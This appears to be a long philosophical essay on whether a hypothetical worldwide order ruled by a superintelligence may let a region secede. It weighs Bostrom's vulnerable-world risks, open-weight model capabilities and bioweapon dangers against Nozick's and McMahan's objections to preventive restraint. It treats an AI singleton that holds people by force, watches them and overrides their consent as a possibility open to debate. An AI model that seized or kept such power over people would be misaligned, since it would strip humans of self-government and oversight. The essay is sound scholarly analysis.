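Secessions that share a cause can look as if one led to the next. Suh, Griffiths and Gunitsky (2025), in *Hegemonic shocks and patterns of secession*, studied movements between 1900 and 2011 and found that attempts at secession came in bursts after the sudden rise or fall of a great power. Such shocks temporarily weaken central governments and help independence movements spread. The attempts that followed were no more likely to succeed than others. However, *The risk of domino secessions* (2024) finds that political elites in the Western Balkans see their region's secession disputes as linked, and that the outcome of one can change what leaders expect in another.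 Refusing a peaceful request to leave may prevent some imitation, but it will not prevent a wave of attempts caused by the government's own weakness.

### A ruler that can keep the peace and tell cases apart

Lincoln expected anarchy because no authority would remain over the fragments. A superintelligence could stop seceded regions from attacking one another, so four thousand small states would not each need an army. But it could do this only by keeping some authority over regions that had supposedly left, and how much it may keep is disputed separately. If the order plans to police a departed region anyway, it cannot consistently refuse the departure for fear of anarchy. Even if the fragments stayed at peace, more independent groups would mean more chances that one of them builds something catastrophic, which is part of the rival-capability objection.

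Fearon thought the best available policy was to support a negotiated partition only when a state refused to treat its minorities decently, but he doubted that anyone could administer it well. States would disguise discrimination, and rebels would provoke repression. Giving a court the power to decide who gets a state, he wrote, "would be to end the states system". Under a worldwide AI-governed order, that system would already have ended. A superintelligence might be able to tell who had discriminated and who had provoked whom, but it would be a party to the case whenever a region wanted to leave its rule.

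A singleton would need a reputation for toughness less than a human government does. In Walter's theory, a government fights early challengers because later ones are unsure how determined it is. Nobody would doubt that a singleton could win a war, and it could remove much of the doubt about its intentions by publishing in advance the conditions under which it would let a region leave. Letting one region leave would then set a precedent only for regions that met the same conditions.

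Human governments already do something like this with cruder categories. According to Bormann and Savun, Griffiths argues that a movement's chances depend on how many other challengers have their own administrative units, not on the total number of challengers. Russia accepted the independence of the other Soviet republics in 1991 but fought two wars to keep Chechnya, which had a lower administrative rank.

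But a reputation depends on what other people believe. A superintelligence might distinguish perfectly between two regions for reasons that, as Rost warns, its citizens could not follow. They might then mistake a sound decision for weakness or favouritism and try to leave too. The conditions for leaving would have to be simple enough for people to check, even if that made them less accurate.

The model in *Domino Secessions* supports the same conclusion. In it, one secession leads to others only if there is safety in numbers and regions are uncertain about one another. A region facing a singleton would be no safer with ten allies than with none, and if AI made small states cheap to run, the region would gain little by joining a larger one. Each region's decision would then depend mainly on its own reasons for leaving.

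The order's worst policy would be to refuse peaceful requests and then make concessions after a revolt. Bormann and Savun found that governments that defeated a rebellion and then granted autonomy were especially likely to face further rebellions. A superintelligence that could win every war would be in that position whenever it conceded anything to rebels. The region of two million people has held a vote and has not used violence. If the order is ever going to let the region leave, the evidence favours doing so now.

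## The objection that a departing group could build dangerous AI or weapons

A region of two million people might be able to devastate the rest of the world, even though it could not conquer it. If a few skilled people with a laboratory could kill hundreds of millions, any territory where nobody could stop them would endanger everyone. This is the rival-capability objection, and it is the best reason an AI-governed order has for refusing to let groups leave.

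### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The theory behind the objection comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physics students would soon have worked out the method, and no government could have collected all the glass. Some people would have destroyed cities out of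 hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

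How dangerous a weapon is depends on how easily people can make it and how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

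The usual remedies would fail against such a germ. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and secrecy ends when somebody else makes the same discovery. Bostrom suggests that even halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful might be enough to cause the catastrophe. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software would monitor in real time. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

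Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without controls of this kind if a single release could kill billions, however well that state governed otherwise and however sincerely it valued privacy. A region that became fully sovereign could go without them, though Bostrom was not writing about secession.

Proposals to control AI have the same weakness. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The caps would work only while nobody could get enough chips elsewhere, and a region that left with a chip factory or a large stock of chips could ignore them. (Aguirre wants the caps to prevent superintelligence altogether, so his plan would rule out the AI-governed order too.)

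### How far the hypothesis supports refusal

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking, and he warned against basing policy on very unlikely extremes. The lack of a trend is a good reply to the claim that the danger is already rising steadily, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, because a black ball could be a sudden discovery with no trend before it.

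*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. An AI-governed order could apply the same reasoning to a departing region without having to prove that anyone there intended to build a weapon. But rule by a superintelligence may also be irreversible. Bostrom warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. The precautionary principle applies to both dangers, so it does not settle which should take priority.

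Bostrom's argument also supports only limited control over a departing region. It favours a power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns and to resolve disputes between states that could end in devastation. It does not justify keeping control of the region's schools, courts or taxes. At most, it justifies refusing the region full sovereignty, which includes the right to run a laboratory or data centre that no outsider may enter.

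### Whether danger removes the right to leave

Most theories of secession barely address risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious fault. It contrasts Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia with Norway's from Sweden. Croatia left without committing itself to protecting its national minorities. Its Serbs remembered the massacres of the Second World War, and Serbian leaders who wanted a larger Serbia easily mobilised them. Few people who knew this history would have expected a peaceful outcome. Norway's departure carried none of these risks, so it would have been unreasonable for Sweden to demand proof of serious injustice before letting the Norwegians go.

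The entry concludes that neither main theory works in every case. The remedial theory, which requires a grievance, gives the better answer when the risk is high, and the plebiscitary theory does when the risk is low.

It then makes the stronger claim that danger can remove a group's right to leave, not just outweigh it. If a departure is very likely to cause mass violence, and the group is not escaping serious injustice, others have no duty to stand aside and may even be obliged to step in. Without that duty, the group has no claim-right to leave. As the risk rises, a group needs to be escaping a graver injustice to have the right, and if its departure would probably set off a nuclear holocaust, even extreme injustice may not be enough.

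Plebiscitary theorists can reply that they claimed only a pro tanto right, which a great enough danger defeats. According to the entry, this reply is inconsistent in Wellman's case, because he makes the viability proviso a condition of having the right at all. It seems arbitrary to say that the risk of a failed state cancels the right while an equal risk to outsiders merely outweighs it.

Wellman could escape the inconsistency by saying that both risks outweigh the right. The two sides would then agree about nearly every case and differ mainly over what the order owes the people it refuses. If the region has a right but the danger outweighs it, the order presumably ought to look for a gentler measure, compensate the region and let it go once the danger has passed. These obligations are harder to explain if the region has no right to leave.

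According to the entry, Buchanan's latest work makes the right to secede depend on whether existing institutions can reduce the risks of secession. Under an AI-governed order, a group's right to leave would therefore grow stronger as the superintelligence got better at containing whatever the group might build. The order could not then claim it could protect everyone and also cite the danger as a reason to keep the region.

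Other philosophers would deny the right more readily. Weltman, in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, argues that a group has a right to secede only if its departure would make the world more just. Otherwise the right "does evaporate", and Weltman accepts that this leaves it with almost no force. A fairly small risk to billions of people could therefore outweigh all that two million would gain from independence. But the theory does not favor the existing order. If the region's independence would make the world more just, the region has a right to leave and may even have a duty to.

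Croatia differs from the AI case because the danger there lay largely in how other people would react to independence. If such reactions always counted against secession, any government could abolish the right to secede by threatening a war. An order should therefore not count violence that it would start itself, but it can fairly count the dangerous AI or weapons that a departing region might build.

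The other difference is that war in the Balkans was likely, while a catastrophe caused by the region might be very unlikely but vastly worse. If there were a 5 percent chance over fifty years that the region would cause the deaths of 15 percent of humanity, the expected loss would be 60 million lives, based on a population of eight billion. So even a departure as friendly as Norway's could be high-risk.

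Even if the region has no right to leave, the order may not be entitled to stop it by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two questions because force also needs a just cause and must be proportionate. Robert Nozick's principle against prior restraint also counts against using force on people who have not yet done anything wrong.

### How small risks add up

Even if the risk from one group is tolerable, the combined risk from many might not be. Suppose each of *n* independent groups has the same chance *q* of causing a catastrophe in any one year. The chance that none does so in *T* years is (1 − *q*)^(*nT*), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nT*).

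The table sets *q* at 0.1 percent and *T* at fifty years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of *q*. The last row uses four thousand states, the number the world could in theory divide into if each had two million people.

| Independent groups | Chance of catastrophe if nobody stops any attempt | Chance if the order stops 99 percent of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 percent | 0.05 percent |
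| 20 | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| 4,000 | almost certain | 86 percent |

An order that could stop 99 percent of attempts might reasonably accept twenty departures. It could not accept four thousand at that rate, because keeping the total risk to 1 percent would require stopping about 99.995 percent of attempts. This is a better argument against unlimited secession than Lincoln's because it does not depend on the fragments fighting one another.

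The formula treats the groups' chances as independent, but they would not be if they all depended on whether a black ball exists. Suppose there is an even chance that no small group can ever make such a weapon, and an even chance that *q* is 0.2 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the figure for twenty groups falls from 63 percent to about 43 percent, while the figure for a single group hardly changes. Uncertainty about whether a black ball exists therefore weakens the argument from the number of groups more than the case against the first departure.

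All these figures overstate the case against exit, because only the risk added by leaving counts against it, and the same people would pose some risk if they stayed. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, operated inside a functioning state.

If the region's yearly risk would be 0.1 percent after independence and 0.08 percent without it, the risk over fifty years would be 4.9 percent or 3.9 percent, so leaving would add one percentage point. If the order watched its inhabitants closely enough to keep the yearly risk at 0.001 percent while the region stayed, leaving would add 4.8 points. The case against letting people leave is therefore stronger when the order watches them more closely, which is an uncomfortable result for those who want to leave because they are watched.

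The risk from an independent region should also be compared with the risk from the same region after a refusal, not before anyone asked to leave. Revenge for perceived injustice is one of the motives Bostrom lists, and a refusal would give that motive to many of the 70 percent who voted for independence. Independence might also slightly reduce the danger of the superintelligence going wrong with nobody outside its control, though two million people could probably do little about it.

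### What a small group could build

The most capable AI is getting more expensive to make, while any fixed level of capability is getting cheaper. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest data centres need nearly a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes. A region of two million people probably has fewer homes than that, so it would struggle to match the best systems of the order it had left.

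A departing group would not need to match the order's AI if an older level of capability was already dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Automated AI research could speed up this decline.

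*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the number of chips needed to train a given model falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The top figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, although some of the capability levels it analyzes imply only 16 to 26. A thousandfold fall would take a little over six years at the lowest rate and about twenty months at the highest. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls on computing would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continued, for example once a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

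Small developers may gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A laboratory with a few hundred chips would have gained much less from either change than a large company did.

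*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) is more favourable to small developers. In its analysis, a developer whose training budget stays at $1,000 eventually starts to catch up with a large company, because each increase in the company's spending buys a smaller improvement, while cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both. But this assumes that both developers gain equally from better algorithms, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes. The *Meek Models* analysis also measures how well a model predicts its training data, not whether it can help someone build a weapon.

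A departing group may not need to train its own model, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with the best closed models, whose developers keep control of them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

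In one test, AISI had AI models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading open model, GLM-5.2, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, but neither completed all 32 steps, and the simulation had no active defenders. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking. It also reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. But open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones.

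A group with hacking tools would still be far from having a weapon that could kill billions. Biology is more worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that AI models outperformed PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks. A group that got good advice from a model would still have to grow an organism, test it and release it, but an independent region with its own biotechnology industry would already have people and equipment for much of that work.

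Today, when companies are free to publish their models, capabilities spread to open models within months. An AI-governed order could forbid publication, but it could not recall every copy that already existed. A departing group would therefore probably start with at least the open models that people had before the order began, and its engineers could improve them. If the people who stayed could use the same models just as freely, the group's departure would add little to the danger.

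### Whether a superintelligence could defend against a late rival

A superintelligence that already governed would start far ahead of a region that left. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary progress. With fewer chips and older models, the region would probably fall further behind every year.

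The order could lose this lead if it deliberately limited its own AI. Some people want a cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans, and an order that kept to such a cap would stop improving its AI while a region without one caught up. The rival-capability objection therefore applies more strongly to a cautious order than to one that improves its AI as fast as it can.

A group can also do terrible harm without overtaking the order, so the balance between attack and defence matters as much as the order's lead. In hacking, a defender with the best models can look for flaws before attackers find them, and AISI describes the lag of open models behind the best ones as time to prepare. The Firefox result shows that this time is wasted if fixes reach users slowly. An order that ran most of the world's computers could presumably deliver fixes very quickly.

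*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists drone swarms among the new weapons AI might bring. A swarm large enough to threaten the world would need factories and would have to cross territory the order controlled. The same is true of missiles. A superintelligence that surrounded the region would have a good chance of seeing such weapons early and destroying them on the way.

An engineered germ would be much harder to stop. A small team might make it in an ordinary laboratory, and once released, it would spread by itself. If cases doubled every three days, a hundred infections would become about 100,000 in a month and 100 million in two months. The order would then have to protect billions of people, many of whom might already be infected.

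AI may also help defenders less against biological weapons than against other threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up computational biology more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. If that is right, AI could speed up the design of a germ before it speeds up the testing of a vaccine against it.

A superintelligence could prepare by monitoring for outbreaks everywhere, filtering the air in buildings and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures might keep an otherwise deadly epidemic small, but they would have to be in place before the pathogen was released. Bostrom thinks a new danger could come with only hours or days of warning.

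The region's government would be easier to deter than a cult, because it would have a territory and two million people to lose. It might still be tempted to develop a germ and a vaccine for its own citizens, then threaten to release the germ to keep the order away. But if it behaved like most governments, the greater danger would come from individuals it failed to police. The risk added by its independence would then depend mainly on how well it supervised its laboratories compared with the order, and on whether outsiders could check.

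Of the three things the region wants, the small defence force is the least worrying. The region's computing becomes more dangerous as AI training gets cheaper, but the order would probably keep a large lead. The biotechnology industry gives the order its strongest ground for refusal, unless the order can already contain an engineered epidemic. Even if it can't, the danger would come from unsupervised laboratories, so the order would have to explain why it could not supervise those and leave the region free in everything else.

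## The case for letting groups leave before they have done any wrong

Nobody in the region of two million people has made a weapon or, as far as anyone knows, planned to make one. Defenders of exit think this matters more than any estimate of what the region might do later, and that people do not have to prove themselves harmless before they may govern themselves.

### Leaving without a grievance

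Wellman compares political ties with marriage and religion. Suppose parents chose their children's spouses, and the law let the children divorce only if the spouse mistreated them. Those children would not have freedom of association, and Wellman thinks people who may leave only an unjust state lack it for the same reason. He limits the right to leave only by the viability proviso, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to refuse a departure that meets it.

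Beran's argument from consent does not require a grievance either, and none of his six grounds for refusing secession concerns danger to the world at large.

Wellman's requirement that the group be able to govern may demand more than it seems. A region with a large biotechnology industry and no means of policing its laboratories would arguably fail it, just as a region without courts would. But to pass, the region would only have to show that it could police its laboratories, not that nobody there would ever misuse them.

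Wellman argues that an election does not bind voters who never had the option of doing without the government. He compares them to a hostage whose kidnapper asks whether she would rather be shot or stabbed. Her answer would not be consent to either. By this reasoning, a worldwide referendum in favour of rule by a superintelligence would not bind a region that could not have stayed out.

A right to leave could help the order here. Tomasi argues in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* that citizens who are free to secede but choose to stay become responsible for taking part in their state. He was writing about individuals, but an order that let regions leave could make a similar claim about those that stayed. That would partly answer Teslo's question about how most of humanity was supposed to consent.

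### Nozick on forbidding a rival

The best-known argument against restraining people who are only potentially dangerous comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines people without a state hiring companies to protect them, and one company coming to dominate the area. He thinks this company has the right to stop outsiders from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, such as reading tea leaves, because those methods endanger its clients now. He then asks whether it also has the right to stop people from joining a rival company that might one day become strong enough to harm its clients.

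Nozick answers with an example from war. According to the usual doctrine, a country may strike a neighbour that is about to attack, but not one that is merely growing stronger. Nozick shows that the obvious explanation, that the first attack is more likely, cannot be right. Suppose experts put the chance that a growing neighbour will attack within ten years at 20 percent. The doctrine doesn't let the country strike. But it does if the neighbour has started a one-week countdown to use a new device that has a 20 percent chance of conquering the country, although the probability is the same.

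Nozick thinks the difference lies in whether anyone still has to decide to do wrong. The neighbour who has started the countdown need do nothing more, while the growing neighbour would still have to choose to attack. Nozick therefore suggests that others may not forbid an act that is harmless without a further major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong.

The strictest of the versions he considers lets others intervene only once the wrongdoer can no longer turn back. The most permissive lets them forbid wrong decisions, acts that carry out those decisions, and acts whose danger doesn't depend on a further wrong decision. Even this version protects people who join or strengthen a rival company, since they may want only to defend themselves. It would also protect a region that became independent and built a data centre, a vaccine laboratory and a small army.

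But the dominant company will be weaker by the time it is entitled to act. Butt argues that this commitment problem leads states to fight separatists early. Nozick replies only that it is "not absurd" to ask the company to wait, which is a modest defence given how much the rule demands.

In a note, he imagines a country that forbids its neighbour to arm itself, absorbs it, and then says that the protection it now provides makes up for the ban. He leaves readers to work out why this would not excuse the aggression. A superintelligence that kept the region by force and pointed to the safety it provided would be making much the same excuse.

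### Accidents and other people's crimes

Nozick's principle protects some of the region's plans better than others. An army cannot invade until somebody orders it to, but a germ can escape from a laboratory without anyone deciding to do wrong. So can an AI that its builders cannot control, however good their intentions. Even Nozick's principle would let others forbid a training run that was dangerous enough in this way.

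The principle is also unclear about crimes by private citizens. Nozick mainly has in mind a person or company that may later decide to do wrong, whereas the region contains two million people who decide separately. He notices that his wording would protect someone who published the plans of bank alarm systems, since the plans are harmless until a burglar uses them, and he leaves such cases open. A government that let its laboratories run without supervision would be a similar case. The order could reasonably object to that negligence, but it would first need evidence that the government had been negligent.

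### What the order would owe people it restrained

Theories of natural rights do not make clear how small a chance of harm violates a person's right not to be harmed. Forbidding every risk would rule out mines and railways. Nozick considers a fixed limit on expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But the natural-rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no minimum harm from which to set the limit.

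He therefore asks what people owe to those they restrain. He gives the example of forbidding an epileptic to drive. The epileptic might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and losing the use of a car is a serious disadvantage where almost everyone drives. Nozick's principle of compensation requires the people who gain safety from the ban to make up for that disadvantage. They need not pay the whole cost of taxis, because the epileptic saves the cost of running a car. Under the same principle, people owe no compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

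Whether the region resembles the epileptic depends on what counts as normal. If only this region lost its laboratories, it would have a clear claim. If the order banned independent laboratories everywhere, it could argue that the region was no worse off than anyone else. That standard would reward the order for restricting everyone, so a defender of exit would compare the region with today's independent states instead.

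To use invented figures, suppose a ban on biotechnology would cost the region $4 billion a year, or $2,000 per resident, after subtracting what the industry would have spent. Everyone else in the world could cover this for about 50 cents each a year. Over fifty years the total would be $200 billion. If the ban cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed 15 percent of humanity by one percentage point, it would save 12 million lives on average, at about $17,000 each. A reduction of one in a million would save 1,200 lives on average, at about $170 million each. Compensation would therefore discourage bans against trivial risks without preventing bans against serious ones. Nozick argues more generally that if a ban costs the people it restrains more than it benefits everyone else, those who want it will not pay enough compensation, and it should lapse.

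Some losses are harder to value in money. Nozick says that if society locked people up only because it predicted they would commit crimes, it might have to house them in something like a guarded resort, so pleasant that others tried to get in. He uses the example to show supporters of preventive detention how much compensation it would require, and he concludes that there is "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint." By the same standard, an order that refused independence altogether might have to make the region so attractive that people elsewhere wanted to move there. Each further restriction would require more compensation, so the order would spend least by forbidding as little as possible.

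The order could also compensate the region in kind, by supplying the medicines it would have made or the protection its army would have given. Similarly, when Nozick's dominant company restrains outsiders, it has to protect them from its own clients. But if the region wanted an army partly because it feared the superintelligence, protection by the superintelligence would not replace that army.

Nozick also sees a problem when many small risks add up to a large one. People may be entitled to limit the total, but he denies that anybody has the right to pick who may continue. An order that could safely let twenty regions go, but not four thousand, would still need a fair way to choose the twenty. Nozick mentions randomly allocating permits, which people could perhaps sell, but points out that each person would do better by staying out of the scheme.

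### Objections to preventive war

If the region left anyway, the order would be using preventive force if it sent in troops. Preventive force is used against a feared danger that is not yet imminent, while pre-emptive force answers an imminent attack. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls it uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal and asks whether it could still be just. His main objection is that defenders of preventive war rarely mention what the people on the other side have done to become liable to attack, meaning that attacking them would not wrong them. Many soldiers killed in a preventive war might have left the army before any aggression took place.

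McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes that gives him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. McMahan allows that it may be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life. Confining him would still be unjust, because he has done nothing, and those who confined him would have to go to great lengths to give him a normal and happy life. McMahan does not rely on Nozick's theory, but he too thinks people may owe compensation even for restraint they were right to impose.

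McMahan accepts some preventive force. In another of his cases, a man is about to be temporarily paralysed, and his enemy has written out a plan to kill him while he is helpless. The police do not believe him. McMahan thinks it is permissible for the man to kill his enemy first, because the enemy has already begun to carry out the plan. He sees a similar justification for Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since Israel had reason to think the reactor was for weapons and could not have bombed it safely once it was running.

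Critics often complain that preventive war punishes people for what they possess or intend. McMahan's examples suggest that this is true of only some preventive wars. If Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction in 2003, possessing them would itself have been a wrong, because it would have broken the 1991 ceasefire agreement. The region has broken no agreement by having laboratories, and nobody has found a plan to misuse them.

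A superintelligence might be able to hold the region without killing anyone, for example by disabling its machines. That would remove the objection about dead soldiers, but the order would still be confining people who had done nothing wrong.

The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), objects to the rule that preventive war would set for everyone. A general permission would let a state attack whenever it thought that fighting now was better than fighting later. He argues that it would:

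- make many more wars permissible;
- rest them on predictions about which reasonable people disagree and frightened leaders judge badly;
- turn rivals into legitimate targets for each other, since each would have to fear that the other might strike first.

If preventive war were permitted, India and Pakistan could each claim a right to attack the other. Luban adds that leaders may not know what they will intend in a few years, and that once a preventive war has begun, nobody will learn whether the prediction behind it was correct.

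The philosopher Randall Dipert disputes part of this. He used game-theory simulations to argue that allowing every nation to wage preventive war would not lead to more wars than forbidding it. But much of Luban's argument depends on how often real leaders would misjudge one another, which simulations cannot establish.

Luban accepts a narrow exception. A state may strike a rogue state that seriously threatens it, but third parties may not do so on its behalf. Henry Shue (2005) read the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy, although Luban's exception probably would not have covered the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exception would not cover the region either, because the region has no record of aggression.

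A superintelligent singleton would have less reason than a human government to worry about starting a cycle of wars, because nobody could fight back for long. But it would have more trouble applying its standard for using force consistently. McMahan points out that the reasons the United States gave for attacking Iraq, including dangerous weapons and threatening language, also applied to the United States. If dangerous capabilities and uncertain intentions are enough to justify force, the region has a much better case against the singleton than the singleton has against it. The singleton could reply that only unjust threats count and that its own rule is just, but McMahan observes that most countries believe that about themselves.

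### Communities outside the order as a safeguard

Defenders of exit can also argue that independent communities would protect the people who stay. Bostrom's singleton would leave nobody outside to receive refugees or show that another way of life worked. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed largely because new leaders lost faith in the system, partly because of the example of richer and freer countries. A worldwide totalitarian government would face no such comparison. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that one would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

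Totalitarian states have sometimes changed because a ruler died and the successor had doubts. A superintelligence need never die, so the example of groups living outside its order would matter more.

Recent work on AI gives another reason to want some people outside the order. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI models learn opinions from people and then pass them back, which entrenches those beliefs. The researchers found sudden and lasting falls in the diversity of ideas in GPT usage records after new versions came out, although other changes could have contributed. If the same thing happened under a worldwide AI-governed order, everyone might come to share the governing AI's mistakes, and nobody would be left outside to notice them.

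In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) make a more general argument against central rule. They advocate communities that govern themselves with blockchains, shared records that no single party controls. They say that centralised government invites tyranny and corruption and has a single point of failure, whereas a well-designed distributed system keeps working when some of its parts fail. The comparison suits failures that stay local, such as a corrupt land registry, but it suits an engineered germ much less well, because the germ could spread from one failed community and bring down the rest.

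How much protection a small region could offer depends on what went wrong. Two million people could not take in a large share of humanity or defeat a superintelligence that wanted to destroy them. They would be more useful against mistakes that the superintelligence was still willing to correct. If it had adopted a bad medical policy, for example, or slowly discouraged people from having children, an independent region could provide evidence of what happened without the policy.

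For this purpose the region would need to reach its own conclusions. If it relied on the order's AI for advice, it might repeat the order's errors, but having its own AI could make it dangerous. Its schools, courts, hospitals and willingness to accept emigrants could provide a comparison without adding much danger. The safeguard is therefore a stronger reason for independence than for freedom to build anything at all.

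### When one act cannot be undone

The main reply is that Nozick's principle works only if others can respond after somebody does wrong, by defending themselves, demanding compensation or punishing the wrongdoer. If the weapon were an engineered germ, they might not know about the attack until people fell ill. The dead could not receive compensation, and punishment would not deter someone who expected to die. Nozick asks a threatened group to accept that it will be weaker later, but an engineered germ might wipe the group out.

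*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* leaves room for this reply. Nozick says that a rule allowing acts only if their victims are fully compensated would in effect forbid acts that cause injuries no compensation could cover. He suggests that the graver a harm is, the lower the probability of it people might tolerate. He also sets aside the question of whether rights may give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". So the book does not show that a region may run a laboratory that could end civilisation.

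But the reply does not justify stopping people at the earliest possible moment. A deliberate attack might happen in five steps:

1. The region becomes independent.
2. It builds a laboratory to make vaccines.
3. Someone there decides to make a weapon.
4. That person makes the germ.
5. That person releases it.

The strictest version of Nozick's principle would make the order wait until the fifth step. The danger of an irreversible act is a good reason to reject that version. The most permissive version already allows action from the third step, when someone has made a wrong decision and begun to act on it. To intervene at the second step, the order would have to show that it could not detect and stop the third and fourth steps in time. To forbid the first step, it would have to show that it could not deal with the laboratory separately after independence.

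An accident leaves the order less time to respond, because there is no decision to do harm that it could detect beforehand. The order could therefore justify banning the particular experiment or training run that might go wrong, even if everyone involved meant well. It would have no similar reason to forbid a small army that it could defeat after an attack.

A singleton could also end the region's independence by force if it later found a danger, though it could not undo the release of a germ. Letting the region go would allow the singleton to learn from how the region behaves. Otherwise it may never find out whether its fears were justified, which Luban also says of a government that starts a preventive war.

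Irreversibility also does not excuse the order from compensating the people it restrains. If it closed a laboratory because nothing else could prevent a catastrophe, the laboratory's scientists would be in much the same position as the boy in McMahan's example. The people made safer could at least pay for what the region had lost.

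## The case for letting groups leave under security conditions

If the danger lies in a few laboratories and data centres, an order can try to control those and give up authority over everything else. Under conditional exit, the region of two million people would end the order's authority over its courts, schools and taxes. To become a full member of the wider order, it would also have to give assurances about what it would build. States have made many similar bargains with new states over armies, debts, naval bases and nuclear warheads, with mixed results.

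### Leaving and being recognised

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the right to secede from the right to recognition. The right to secede is the right to reject a state's authority over a territory and try to set up a new government there. The right to recognition is the right to have other states treat that government as a legitimate state, with all of a state's powers and duties. A group that has suffered grave abuses might have the right to secede immediately, but gain the right to recognition only after giving credible assurances that it will respect the minorities inside its borders. According to the entry, this distinction has merit whichever theory of secession one holds.

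Separating the two rights gives outsiders some influence without force. New states will accept conditions to get recognition because it brings better terms of trade, loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and a say in making international law. The entry's example concerns minority rights, so extending it to AI and weapons is an inference. However, European governments did ask new states for promises about nuclear weapons in 1991.

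Lawyers disagree about whether recognition helps to make a territory a state (the constitutive view) or only acknowledges that a territory that governs itself effectively already is one (the declaratory view). Bossacoma Busquets (2019), in *Morality and Legality of Secession*, defends a constitutive view so that principles as well as effective control decide which new states emerge. He gives minority nations a right to leave even without a grievance, subject to seven principles, including avoiding serious damage to third parties. He would relax the requirements for a nation that its state had treated unjustly. An AI-governed order that accepted this view could insist on safety conditions for leaving, but less strictly for groups it had wronged.

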